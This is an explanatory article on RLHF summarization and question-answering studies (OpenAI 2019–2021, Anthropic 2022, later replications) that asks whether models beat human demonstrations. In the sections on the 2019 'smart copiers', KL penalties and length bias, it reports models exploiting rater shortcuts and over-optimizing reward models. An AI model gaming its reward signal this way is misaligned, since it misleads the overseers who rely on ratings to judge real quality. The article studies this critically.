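# Preference-trained language models whose outputs are rated above human demonstrations

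## What does it mean for a model to beat a human demonstration?

Preference training is a family of methods for improving a language model, a program that generates text, by having people choose between its outputs. The older approach trains the model to imitate examples written by people, called demonstrations. Since 2019, researchers have found that models trained on choices can produce summaries and answers that people rate above those other people wrote for the same task. This finding is about what raters (the people who judge outputs) chose. It would take more evidence to show that the model writes better than its raters can, and more still to show that its writing is good in ways the raters could not have noticed.

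*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), a paper from OpenAI, gives a small example of such a win. It used posts from the discussion site Reddit, where people often add a one- or two-sentence summary to a long post. In one post, a 20-year-old man wrote that he had his first ever date the next day. He had been with a girlfriend for three years, but they had never actually dated. He had met the new girl at a festival a few days before, and they were going to cycle to the beach. The weather was not good enough for swimming, and he wanted to know what to bring and what to do. His own summary began "First date after 3 years in a relationship, going to the beach, terrified" and then asked those two questions. The preference-trained model's summary mentioned a first ever date tomorrow and cycling to the beach, asked for tips on what to do and bring, added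 that the writer was a bit nervous and excited, and ended with "Thanks!"

Stiennon and colleagues judged a summary by how faithfully it conveys the post to someone who reads nothing else. There is a reasonable case for the model's version by that standard. A stranger who read only the man's own line would probably think he had just come out of a long relationship, and "terrified" is stronger than anything in the post. The model's version omits the festival and includes an unnecessary word of thanks. Stiennon and colleagues picked this post because it is short, so it is only an example, but across the dataset raters preferred such a model's summaries to the posters' own in well over half of comparisons.

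In this experiment, the posters' summaries were both the demonstrations that the model first learned to imitate and the reference texts with which the researchers compared its outputs.

### How a model learns from choices

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Stiennon and colleagues used 200 to 300 billion tokens from web pages, books and Wikipedia. A model at this stage does little except continue text. Lambert gives an example in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), where the model might follow the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with a question about the capital of Germany.

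Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to imitate demonstrations, which here are the summaries attached to about 123,000 Reddit posts, minus a small share held back for testing. The training raises the probability that the model gives to each human summary, token by token. Stiennon and colleagues point out that this objective does not distinguish an important error, such as a made-up fact, from the choice of one synonym over another. They also note that it pushes the model to reproduce all the demonstrations, including the bad ones.

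For each post, the researchers then gathered summaries from several sources, including the current model, earlier versions of it and the original poster. They showed these in pairs to raters, who picked the better summary in each pair. The finished dataset holds 64,832 of these comparisons, and raters didn't have to write any summaries to make them.

People cannot sit beside the model and judge the million summaries it produces in the last stage of training, so the researchers fitted a stand-in for them, the reward model. They took the supervised model and altered it to output a single number, a score, for any post and summary. They then adjusted it to make this quantity as small as possible:

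$$\text{loss}(r_\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_0,\,y_1,\,i)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_i) - r_\theta(x,y_{1-i})\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the post, $y_0$ and $y_1$ are the two summaries, and $i$ is the index of the one the rater preferred, so $y_i$ is the winner and $y_{1-i}$ the loser. $D$ is the set of all comparisons, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over it. $r_\theta$ is the score, and $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers inside the reward model. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that the winner wins. If the reward model scores both summaries the same, that probability is 0.5 and the comparison adds 0.69 to the loss. If it scores the winner two points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the comparison adds 0.13. If it scores the loser two points higher, the comparison adds 2.13. Reducing the average loss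 over tens of thousands of comparisons pushes the scores toward whatever raters tend to like.

The Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of pairwise contests, gives each item a hidden strength, or score, and converts the gap between two scores into the probability that one item beats the other. Lambert notes that only the gaps matter, since adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. This let Stiennon and colleagues set the average score of the human reference summaries to zero. If a summary scores 1, the reward model predicts that it will beat a typical human summary about 73% of the time.

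In the last stage the model produces summaries, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) shifts the model toward the kinds of summary that score well. The full reward has a second term:

$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

$\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}_\phi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with adjustable parameters $\phi$, assigns to summary $y$ for post $x$. $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the supervised model assigned to the same summary. The logarithm of their ratio grows as the new model favors summaries that the supervised model would rarely have produced, and $\beta$ sets how heavily this drift is penalized. Researchers call this the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of that logarithm over the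 new model's outputs. In the main run with the larger model, which had 6.7 billion parameters, $\beta$ was 0.05 and the divergence was 14, so the average penalty was 0.7 points. A divergence of 14 corresponds to summaries about 1.2 million times as probable under the new model as under the supervised one, or roughly 1.4 times as probable per token for a summary of just over 40 tokens.

The penalty preserves some variety in the outputs. It also keeps them close to the kind of text the reward model was trained to score, which matters because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgments. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a web page about the same work, shows what hard optimization against the reward model can produce. A 28-year-old man had written a post wondering whether he was too old to take up gymnastics, and the summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees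 start pursuing gymnastics hobby".

Best-of-n is a simpler way to use a reward model than reinforcement learning. The imitation-trained model generates n summaries, the reward model scores them, and the researcher keeps the top one. Lambert stresses that this leaves the model unchanged, so every summary selected is one the model could already have produced. When Stiennon and colleagues compared the two methods at the same average reward, raters found the quality about the same, although reinforcement learning had moved the model further from its starting point.

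### What a win rate measures

A model's win rate against an opponent is the probability that a rater prefers the model's output to the opponent's when both respond to the same prompt. This probability is averaged over a chosen set of prompts and over the outputs from each source.

A model has to win more than 50% of comparisons to beat the human demonstrations. If it imitated the posters perfectly, with the same mixture of good and careless summaries, raters could not tell its work from theirs and the votes would split evenly. A supervised model can in principle do a little better than that, since always picking the most probable words may avoid individual writers' occasional mistakes. In the Reddit experiment, however, a large supervised model won only 43% of its comparisons with the human summaries, while a preference-trained model a tenth of its size won 61%.

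The field has good reason to rely on win rate. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) set two conditions for scoring a model from comparison data alone. The score must rise when raters become more likely to prefer an output, and it must weight prompts and outputs by how often they occur. They proved that only win rate meets both conditions, allowing for a rescaling of the preference probabilities.

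A win rate depends on the prompts, the opponent, the raters, and the instructions the raters follow. A model can beat a hurried amateur most of the time and still lose to a careful writer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C about 78% of the time, but Zhang and Ranganath remark that real preferences need not obey this. A win rate also ignores margins, so a 70% win rate could consist of seven narrow wins and three heavy defeats.

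### Writing, judging and real quality

Writing ability is how good a text a person can produce for the task. Judging ability is how reliably the same person can tell which of two texts is better. These abilities need not rise or fall together, and many people who could not write a decent sonnet can pick the better of two. The actual quality of a text is a third quantity, and a rater's vote is only evidence about it.

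A second Reddit post shows that raters can prefer the less accurate summary. A woman whose mother had left when she was 14 feared that shopping for a wedding dress would turn her into a "blubbering baby" in front of her future mother-in-law and offend her. She also had trouble with her bridal party. One summary said she had doubts about trying on dresses and about whether the bridal party could get things done. The other said only that she would cry like a baby and offend her mother-in-law. Four of seven raters chose the summary about doubts. Stiennon and colleagues, who picked the pair as a hard case, call that summary inaccurate because the woman never explicitly says she has doubts about trying on dresses. They consider the other summary entirely accurate but too narrow.

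The four raters may have applied their instructions well. The instructions listed the qualities of a good summary in rough order of importance, with capturing the essence of the post above accuracy. But a model trained on votes like these also learns to put essence ahead of accuracy, and a high win rate does not show whether its summaries are true.

Even "real quality" has to be judged by some standard. Stiennon and colleagues defined the task as producing the best possible summaries by their own judgment, and hired raters because they could not make all the comparisons themselves. On a subset of comparisons, the raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. When judges disagree this often, a claim about real quality needs stronger evidence than one more rater's preference, such as a fact check or the opinion of people with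 more skill or more time.

Two claims about preference-trained models are often made together. The writing claim is that the models write better outputs than their raters could. The judging claim is that the outputs are good in ways the raters could not have recognized. The writing claim can be true while the judging claim is false, if every improvement was one that raters could recognize and reward but not produce.

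The claims also need different evidence. A win rate can support the writing claim, provided the losing texts came from the raters or from people who write at least as well. It is poor evidence for the judging claim, because a merit that raters cannot detect does not affect their votes. Only a check from outside the group of raters could reveal such a merit.

### Why the difference matters

The idea of training on judgments instead of demonstrations is older than its use on summaries. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) proposed it for tasks in which people can recognize the behavior they want but cannot necessarily demonstrate it, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a very nonhuman body. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly assumed that, for many tasks people want solved, "evaluation of outcomes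 is easier than producing the correct behavior". If that holds, people can train systems to do things they could not do themselves. Leike, Krueger and colleagues argued that demonstrations do not allow this, because the person giving them must already know how to perform the task nearly as well as possible.

Leike and colleagues used "easier" loosely, to mean taking less labor, less effort or fewer insights. They made an exception for yes-or-no questions, whose answers can be as hard to judge as to produce unless the person also asks for an explanation. In the terms used here, they assumed that people can judge better than they can write, which supports the writing claim but not the judging claim. For work too complex for people to evaluate directly, they proposed having already trained systems help with the evaluation.

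Practice has since changed in a way that fits the assumption. According to Lambert, most demonstrations now come from stronger models because few human writers can match their answers at scale, but leading laboratories still treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage.

In *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, Bowman (2023) concludes more broadly that human performance on a task does not set an upper limit on a model's performance. His two reasons are that models train on far more text than any person reads, and that reinforcement learning rewards responses people find helpful without anyone having to demonstrate them. As evidence, he cites the Reddit experiment, in which he says people taught models to do some simple tasks "more accurately than the humans themselves".

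Bowman's reading is a strong form of the writing claim, and it goes beyond the experiment. Reddit users wrote the losing summaries, condensing their own troubles for strangers. The model was taught by paid raters, and Stiennon and colleagues didn't compare its summaries with any the raters had written. Bowman's reading therefore depends on the further premise that the raters would have written no better than the posters.

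## What did the summarization experiments find?

A year before the 2020 Reddit experiment, some of the same researchers trained a model whose summaries were rated above human ones by a much wider margin, but they thought the raters had got it wrong. Their diagnosis shaped the 2020 experiment and is the main reason to take its smaller win more seriously.

### A model that learned to copy

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained separate versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 774 million parameters, to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. The posts came from TL;DR, a dataset named after the abbreviation for "too long; didn't read" that Reddit users put before summaries of their own posts. The articles came from CNN and the Daily Mail, and the highlights published with each article served as its reference summary.

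Raters working for Scale AI, a data-labeling company, saw four summaries of a text and picked the best. Each of the main models learned from 60,000 of these choices and no demonstrations. In the final test, three raters compared summaries from two sources for each of 1,024 posts or articles, and the source that most of them chose won that text. The table gives the share of texts won by the source named first.

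| Comparison | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Preference-trained model against human references | 96% | 84% |
| Preference-trained model against supervised model | 97% | 80% |
| Preference-trained model against the text's first three sentences | 45% | 40% |
| The text's first three sentences against human references | 97% | 89% |

The last two rows make the first look much less impressive. A program that returns the first three sentences of a text beat the human summaries slightly more often than the language model did, and it narrowly beat the language model too. These win rates fit the Bradley–Terry model almost exactly. If the opening sentences beat the human summaries 97% of the time, and the language model beats the opening sentences 45% of the time, then the language model should beat the human summaries 96% of the time. On news, the same calculation gives 84%. We would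 expect this pattern if raters saw the language model's summaries as a slightly worse version of the opening sentences.

The model had learned to copy. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. In the human summaries, about 1% of sentences on Reddit and 3% on news appeared in the source. The model copied selectively, and Ziegler and colleagues called their models "smart copiers". For example, it began its summary with the first three words of the post 28% of the time overall, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with "hi", "okay" or something similar.

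Copying sentences from the source usually keeps a summary accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries per model from each dataset and found that 26 of the preference-trained model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for the supervised model. They had told raters to penalize inaccuracy but had not told them to penalize copying, so the raters may have rewarded copied sentences simply because they were accurate.

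That can't explain why copied text also beat the human references. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a web page about the same work, reports that the researchers found the references accurate and better at capturing the overall message. They concluded that raters wanted to work fast and had settled on the rule "if the summary copies, then select it." The agreement figures fit this account. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with the raters 46% of the time. Random choices would have agreed 25% of the time.

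Ziegler and colleagues also warned about testing a model on the same pool of people who trained it. A high win rate in such a test shows that the model has learned to match those people's judgments, including any shortcuts they take. In the study itself, raters preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones almost every time, but the researchers did not think the model's summaries were better.

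### Better raters and cleaner data

The researchers put much of the blame on how they had collected raters' choices. In 2019 they fed the choices into training while it ran, so by the time they identified a poor rater, some of that person's choices had often already shaped the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues therefore switched to batches. They sent raters a large set of comparisons, retrained the models on everything collected so far, and then sent another set.

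The researchers also spent far more effort on the raters. They first made many comparisons on their own and discussed their disagreements with a small group of raters, then wrote instructions for everyone else. New recruits went through paid training, where for some pairs they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept only the recruits who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. They paid by the hour rather than by the comparison, which weakens the incentive to rush. They answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and video calls, and dismissed the raters who did worst.

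Before seeing the post, raters read each summary and wrote down what it seemed to mean. This made shortcuts harder and often exposed ambiguities that someone who already knew the story would have missed. Raters then saw the post and marked, on a nine-point scale, which summary was better and how confident they were. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could see who disagreed with whom. Most batches also included pairs that compared a supervised model's summary with the poster's own. Raters' verdicts on those pairs stayed about the same over the months, which suggests that their standards did not drift.

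Stiennon and colleagues cleaned the posts in a similar way. They started with about 3 million, removed duplicates, kept only forums that a general reader could follow, and dropped posts that were too long for the model or dealt with subjects such as suicide. That left 287,790. They then removed any post whose summary was heavily profane, shorter than 24 tokens or longer than 48, which left 123,169. About two-thirds of these concern relationships, so the headline result is mostly about summarizing people's accounts of their love lives and families.

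The length limits were meant to keep the human and model summaries close enough in length to compare. They also slightly raised the quality of the human summaries, since the reward model scored the discarded ones at least half a point lower on average than those that were kept.

About 28,000 of the roughly 65,000 comparisons used to train the final reward model included the poster's own summary. The reward model therefore learned directly from cases in which raters preferred or rejected a human summary.

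### How far the raters agreed

On pairs of summaries by the smaller supervised model, where the researchers had made the most judgments of their own, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points) and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (±4 points). Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. In 2019, raters had agreed with researchers much less than researchers agreed with one another, and these results show that the gap had closed. Given the margins of error, the figures don't show that raters understood the task better than the researchers.

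Agreement ranged from about 65% for the weakest raters on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best raters on the easiest. On the comparisons behind the main results, raters agreed with researchers 73% of the time and with one another just as often.

Disagreement on this scale doesn't by itself cast doubt on a win, because random mistakes by raters pull a win rate toward 50% and make a real advantage look smaller. A worse source can win overall only if most raters err in the same direction, as they apparently did over copying in 2019. The agreement figures give only limited protection against this, because the researchers selected raters who agreed with them and then coached them to agree more. High agreement therefore shows that the raters had learned the researchers' standard, probably including any blind spots the researchers shared.

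A change in raters' preferences is a more direct sign that the retraining worked. In 2019, raters preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the poster's summary 97% of the time. In 2020, raters scored such simple extracts of Reddit posts poorly. The tests are not identical, since the 2020 posts were filtered, but the choice of posts probably doesn't explain such a large reversal.

### What the 2020 models achieved

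The preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters won 61% of its comparisons with the posters' summaries, while the supervised model with 13 billion won 43%. The larger preference-trained model, with 6.7 billion, won about 70%. These models are small by current standards and the 2020 comparison is old, but it is still worth studying closely because few later experiments include such thorough documentation of their raters.

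Stiennon and colleagues also asked raters to score single summaries from 1 to 7 on four qualities:

- Coverage is how much of the post's important information the summary includes.
- Accuracy is whether the post supports what the summary says. Any unsupported statement, however small, limits the score to 5.
- Coherence is how easy the summary is to read on its own.
- Overall quality is how well the summary represents the post, all things considered.

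Raters gave a perfect overall score to 45% of the larger preference-trained model's summaries, compared with 23% of the posters' summaries and 20% of those from the supervised model of the same size. The preference-trained model's advantage therefore went beyond narrow wins between mediocre summaries, but raters still saw room for improvement in more than half of its summaries.

Preference training improved on supervised training in all four qualities, most of all in coverage. Coherence could improve only a little because every model already scored high on it. Across the models, coverage also correlated closely with the overall score. The model therefore improved mainly at choosing what to include in a summary.

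An ordinary reader can tell what a summary leaves out by comparing it with the post, so these scores don't support the judging claim.

Copying, the 2019 explanation, does not explain these results. Stiennon and colleagues measured copying by finding the longest sequence of word pairs that appears in the same order in both post and summary, then dividing its length by the number of word pairs in the summary. The larger preference-trained model scored 46%, slightly below the 49% of the supervised model of the same size. The smaller one scored 53%, a little above the 49% of its supervised counterpart. Both copied far less than a model that takes whole sentences from the post most of the time.

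### Taking length into account

Length is a more serious rival explanation. The preference-trained models wrote longer summaries than the posters did, and a longer summary can include more of the post. If raters simply prefer longer texts, a model could be rated higher just for writing more.

To estimate how much length mattered, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, to the raters' comparisons. It predicts the winner from two things: which sources wrote the summaries and how their lengths compare. In symbols, it has this form:

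$$\log\frac{P(A\text{ beats }B)}{P(B\text{ beats }A)} = s_A - s_B + \gamma\,\log\frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the strengths of the two sources, as in the Bradley–Terry model, $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of their summaries, and $\gamma$ is how strongly length influences raters. Fitting the equation to many comparisons separates how much of each win is associated with the source from how much is associated with length. The researchers then set the last term to zero, as if both summaries were equally long, and calculated the resulting win rate.

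Controlling for length lowered the larger model's win rate by about 5 points, to about 65%. In log-odds, this is a drop from 0.85 to 0.62, so length accounts for roughly a quarter of the model's advantage over the reference summaries. It also accounts for about a third of the gap between the preference-trained and supervised models of that size. When the researchers sorted the summaries by length, the larger preference-trained model beat both the supervised model and the reference summaries at every length.

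The adjustment is imperfect because it assumes that length affects ratings equally whoever wrote the summary. It also removes all the benefit of length, although some of it may be deserved. A 45-token summary that mentions the crucial detail is better than a 30-token summary that leaves it out, provided the reader has time for 15 more tokens. Stiennon and colleagues accept that the right trade-off between brevity and coverage is partly arbitrary. The 65% figure is therefore probably best read only as an estimate of how often the model would win if it had to be as brief as the posters.

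There is some evidence that training exaggerated the raters' preference for longer summaries. The researchers asked people to improve summaries with small edits, then had other people and the reward model compare the old and new versions. When the edit made the summary shorter, people chose the improved version 76% of the time, while the larger reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. A model trained to maximize that reward model's scores would learn to write somewhat longer summaries than the raters wanted.

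### The same models on news

Stiennon and colleagues also gave their Reddit-trained models news articles, with no further training, and asked raters to score the summaries from 1 to 7. The larger preference-trained model averaged 5.25 overall, compared with 4.41 for the supervised model trained on Reddit demonstrations. The human-written news references scored higher than both, averaging 5.54. The preference-trained model's summaries were shorter than the references, averaging about 175 characters against 314, and its scores rose with length, so it might have matched the references if it had written more.

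The first three sentences of the article scored 6.23, higher than any of these. This looks like the copying problem of 2019, but this time the researchers read a sample of the raters' explanations and found their judgments reasonable, partly because the news references had faults. Stiennon and colleagues had chosen to train on Reddit because copying does well on news.

### Repeating the Reddit result

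In both 2019 and 2020, the raters who judged the finished models came from the group whose choices had trained those models. A later experiment at Google partly fixed this. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) trained a small version of PaLM 2 on the same posts, using a different reinforcement learning algorithm. The human comparisons used for training came from OpenAI's raters, but Google ran the final test, in which human evaluators ranked the results.

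Lee and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether a model could replace the human raters in training. They fitted one reward model to OpenAI's human comparisons and another to preferences from a larger version of PaLM 2. For each comparison, PaLM 2 read the post and the two summaries, wrote out its reasoning, and gave a probability that each summary was better. Because the order of the summaries can affect a model's preference, they ran every pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities.

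Evaluators preferred summaries from the model trained on human choices to the posters' own 80% of the time, and those from the model trained on AI choices 79% of the time. When they compared the two models' summaries directly, they preferred each equally often. Training a model to write summaries that evaluators prefer to the posters' own therefore does not require new human comparisons for the task.

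The replication makes it much less likely that the 2020 result was specific to one company's models or one group of evaluators. The rise from 70% to 80% is harder to interpret because the evaluators, their instructions and the underlying models all differed. Lee and colleagues found that their models also wrote longer summaries. Both models still beat a supervised one after they adjusted for length, but they did not adjust the 80% and 79% win rates against the posters' summaries.

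The replication also cannot show that the posters were hard to beat, because it compared its models with the same Reddit summaries. If those summaries are weak, both experiments overstate the models' performance to the same extent. There is reason to suspect that they are. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) paid experienced annotators to summarize posts from this dataset. Evaluators preferred the new summaries to the posters' own 72% of the time, about as often as OpenAI's raters had preferred the larger preference-trained model.

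Most later repetitions use a language model as the judge. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt OpenAI's procedure with openly available models and published the code. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rated the summaries from their best model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, above the posters' own summaries nearly 80% of the time. Their preference-trained models beat supervised ones at every summary length. The win rate also rose with length, and Huang and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-3.5 is biased toward longer summaries or the longer ones were better.

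By 2025 the dataset had become a standard test for new training methods. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) studied how to divide a fixed budget between demonstrations and comparisons. They used GPT-4o to compare summaries from newer models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, against the Reddit references. On summarization, training on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked about as well as training on 20,000, three-quarters of them demonstrations.

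*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) also compares a trained model's summaries with the posters' own, using GPT-4 as the judge. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) uses a supervised model as the baseline, and GPT-4 preferred the output of ordinary preference training about 70% of the time. *HAEPO* (2025) reports human ratings, but only of models trained in different ways. None of these experiments repeats the original test, in which people chose between a model's summary and the poster's.

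A recent comparison of human and model summaries on other datasets had the opposite result. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on much harder material than Reddit posts, such as very long documents, groups of several documents, and texts in many languages. Three raters ranked each human reference against the five models' summaries without knowing which was which. The references won between 66% and 90% of their pairings, depending on the model.

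These models are far more capable than anything OpenAI had in 2020, so the reversal must come from the task, the reference texts or the way the raters judged. The scores for separate qualities also reversed. Liu and colleagues' raters scored the human texts higher for informativeness and faithfulness, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 higher for coherence. On Reddit, preference training had improved coverage more than any other quality.

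## What did the question-answering and assistant experiments find?

The summarization experiments did not compare a model with the people who trained it. OpenAI's next experiment came closer by comparing answers from WebGPT, a 2021 question-answering system, with answers written by paid contractors. Contractors from the same workforce judged the answers.

### WebGPT and its demonstrators

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) took nearly all their questions from Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. One typical question was why we decided certain words are "bad" and don't belong in social settings.

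The model, a version of OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3, looked for answers through a text-only web browser. At each step it received a written description of the question, the current page and its past actions, then issued one of a few commands, such as searching Bing, following a link, scrolling, or quoting a passage. Each quoted passage became a reference. Once the search ended, the model wrote an answer of about a paragraph using the question and the references. The researchers blocked Reddit and Quora so that it couldn't copy other people's answers.

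GPT-3 had not been trained to use these commands, so the researchers collected 6,209 demonstrations of people answering questions with the same browser, along with 21,548 comparisons between pairs of answers. About 16,000 of the comparisons were used to train the final reward model, and the rest were used for evaluation. The best system used best-of-n, in which a model with 175 billion parameters, trained only to imitate the demonstrations, generated 64 answers to each question and the system returned the one that the reward model scored highest.

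Fifty-six contractors, most with a university degree, supplied the demonstrations and comparisons. A demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10. In the full comparison procedure, raters judged how trustworthy the references were and marked how well they supported each claim before giving an overall verdict. Raters had to decide whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported a claim, but didn't have to research whether it was true. They agreed with the researchers 74% of the time and with one another 73% of the time, similar to the rates in the 2020 summarization experiment.

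On new questions, raters preferred the model's answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time, with each tie counted as half a win. Choosing among the 64 answers helped, since the chosen answers won 68% of comparisons with the imitation-trained model's ordinary ones.

A win rate of 56% is modest, but it supports the writing claim better than the larger wins on Reddit summaries do, because the human answers were written by trained people from the same workforce as the raters. They had clear instructions and 15 minutes for each answer.

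The comparison still favored the model in some ways. The model had 64 attempts at each question, while a demonstrator submitted one answer. A contractor who wrote several answers and submitted the best would presumably have done better too. The demonstrators also had to use a stripped-down browser that was built for a language model and showed no pictures, so Nakano and colleagues describe the result as human-level use of that browser, which is narrower than human-level research. Finally, they ran the test by the same procedure as the training comparisons, so the reward model had already learned the standard raters would apply to the answers it chose.

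### Why the larger win means less

Nakano and colleagues also compared the model's answers with the highest-voted Reddit answer to each question, and raters preferred the model's answer 69% of the time. They removed the model's references and citations because Reddit answers don't usually have any. They hired new contractors who had never seen the detailed instructions, gave them a much shorter set, and asked them which answer was more accurate, which was easier to follow, and which would help the questioner more.

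The researchers consider the 56% preference over human demonstrations more meaningful than the result against Reddit answers, mainly because they could tell what it measured. The Reddit comparison left out citations, which makes an answer's facts hard to check even with a search engine. Its instructions were also short, so it is unclear what the raters rewarded, whereas the contractors who wrote demonstrations and those who judged them had worked from very similar criteria. Raters could often have guessed which answer was WebGPT's, since its answers don't sound like Reddit posts even without citations, while the demonstrators wrote in much the same style as the model.

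People also go to ELI5 for original, simplified explanations, which neither set of instructions asked raters to look for, and many questions there attract only a few careless replies. The researchers picked the question about bad words at random, and Reddit's top reply doesn't answer it. The reply recommends a podcast about swearing and adds that curse words and swear words are different things.

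The demonstrator's answer to the same question is far more substantial. The demonstrator cites three passages, discusses obscenity law, and gives the history of two slurs, but takes a long time to get to why people object to such words. The model's answer starts with the point that each word has its own history, then adds that bad words tend to concern bodily functions or to insult people for their religion, skin color, ability or gender. A rater could reasonably prefer the model's answer because it is more direct, although it stays close to the wording of a single public radio page.

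If raters had applied the same standard in both tests, the Bradley–Terry model would imply that the demonstrators' answers beat Reddit's about 64% of the time. The standards differed, so this figure is rough, but it suggests that much of the 69% came from the weakness of the Reddit answers.

### A later test that WebGPT did not win

Two years later, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), a group mostly at Tsinghua University, tested WebGPT against people again and got a less favorable result. In *WebGLM*, they had built a smaller and faster question-answering system and wanted to compare it with its rivals. They randomly chose 200 of the 272 questions for which OpenAI had published WebGPT's answers. For each question, they collected answers from four systems, removed the citation marks, and mixed in an answer written by a person. Evaluators then ranked all five answers by qualities such as correctness,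 informativeness and truthfulness.

The large WebGPT model's answer ranked above the human answer 45% of the time. The figure was 43% for WebGLM, 21% for the commercial search assistant Perplexity.ai, and 18% for a WebGPT model with 13 billion parameters.

With 200 questions and one ranking for each, chance alone could move the 45% by about 7 points in either direction. WebGPT may therefore have been level with these human answers, but the result is hard to square with a true win rate of 56%. The three tests of the large model differed in several ways at once:

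| Test | Human answers | References shown? | How people judged | WebGPT's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, demonstrators | Contractors' answers from the same browser | Yes | In pairs, by detailed criteria that put support first | 56% |
| OpenAI, Reddit | Highest-voted replies | No | In pairs, by brief instructions | 69% |
| WebGLM | Answers written by people | No | By ranking five answers for general quality | 45% |

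The missing citations can't be the whole explanation, because WebGPT won easily against Reddit answers without them, but they may matter more against a competent opponent. In a separate evaluation that showed the references, Liu and colleagues had 15 people with master's-level education score each system from 0 to 3 on several qualities. Of the four systems, the large WebGPT model scored highest for correctness (2.89) and accurate citation (2.84) but lowest for fluency (2.46). Removing the citations took away one of its strengths, while raters could still see its weakest quality, fluency.

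One of the published answers shows how this could happen. When asked why screens don't turn their pixels off to show black, WebGPT reported what "Schindler found" when measuring a 17-inch monitor, but didn't explain who Schindler is. A reference might excuse that, but without one the sentence reads like part of someone else's article.

The human answers used for comparison also seem to have been different. The two that Liu and colleagues print are short, plain and slightly unidiomatic, though the one about screens answers the question immediately, opening with "It's not true for all types of screens". Neither looks much like the demonstrator's heavily referenced answer about bad words.

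The change of judges and criteria probably mattered most. In OpenAI's test, the reward model had selected each answer to suit raters who put well-supported claims first, and the demonstrators had worked to almost the same standard. The evaluators in China had not helped train WebGPT and judged general quality. The 56% result is good evidence that the model did slightly better than its demonstrators at OpenAI's task, but weaker evidence that readers with other priorities would choose its answers over a person's.

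### An assistant against hired writers

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic tested a general assistant instead of a system for one task. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with language models and chose between two possible replies at each turn. The researchers used these choices to train models with up to 52 billion parameters, and updated the best models about once a week with new comparisons. They trained one model to be both helpful and harmless, and another only to be helpful.

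For a comparison with people, the researchers hired freelance writers on Upwork, chosen for their past success and good reviews. These writers were a separate group from the crowdworkers. After seeing a few examples, they wrote both sides of fairly ideal conversations between a person and an assistant.

The researchers then deleted the assistant's last reply from each conversation and had each model generate 17 replacements. They ranked each model's replies with a preference model, Anthropic's name for a reward model, and kept the one in the middle. Crowdworkers ranked the writer's reply along with the one from each model. They preferred the helpful and harmless model's reply to the writer's 56% of the time, and the helpful-only model's reply 51% of the time.

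Bai and colleagues read this as rough equality, with the models slightly ahead. Even rough equality is interesting, because these writers, unlike the crowdworkers, had been hired for their writing. It suggests that people can train a model by choosing between replies until they like its work about as much as experienced freelancers' work. But the researchers gave good reasons for caution.

The researchers thought many of the prompts were "softball questions", common and open-ended enough for a model to handle easily. One prompt asked the model to tell the writer all about fracking. The same writer's own answer, which was meant to be ideal, began by admitting to not knowing exactly how fracking works, then listed its harms with a statistic the researchers thought arguably misleading. The model explained that fracking uses high-pressure water to release oil, then gave the arguments on both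 sides. The researchers thought the model's answer might simply be better in this case.

The researchers believed they could easily have come up with many questions on which people would do better than the model. When they asked it whether five is greater than seven, it said yes. After they pointed out that seven is five plus two, it gave a muddled explanation that ended by calling five the smaller number. They also doubted that anyone would get much practical value from asking an assistant for the kinds of help in the writers' conversations. On real work, they expected their models to fall well short of a sophisticated human assistant answering by chat, even one with no internet access.

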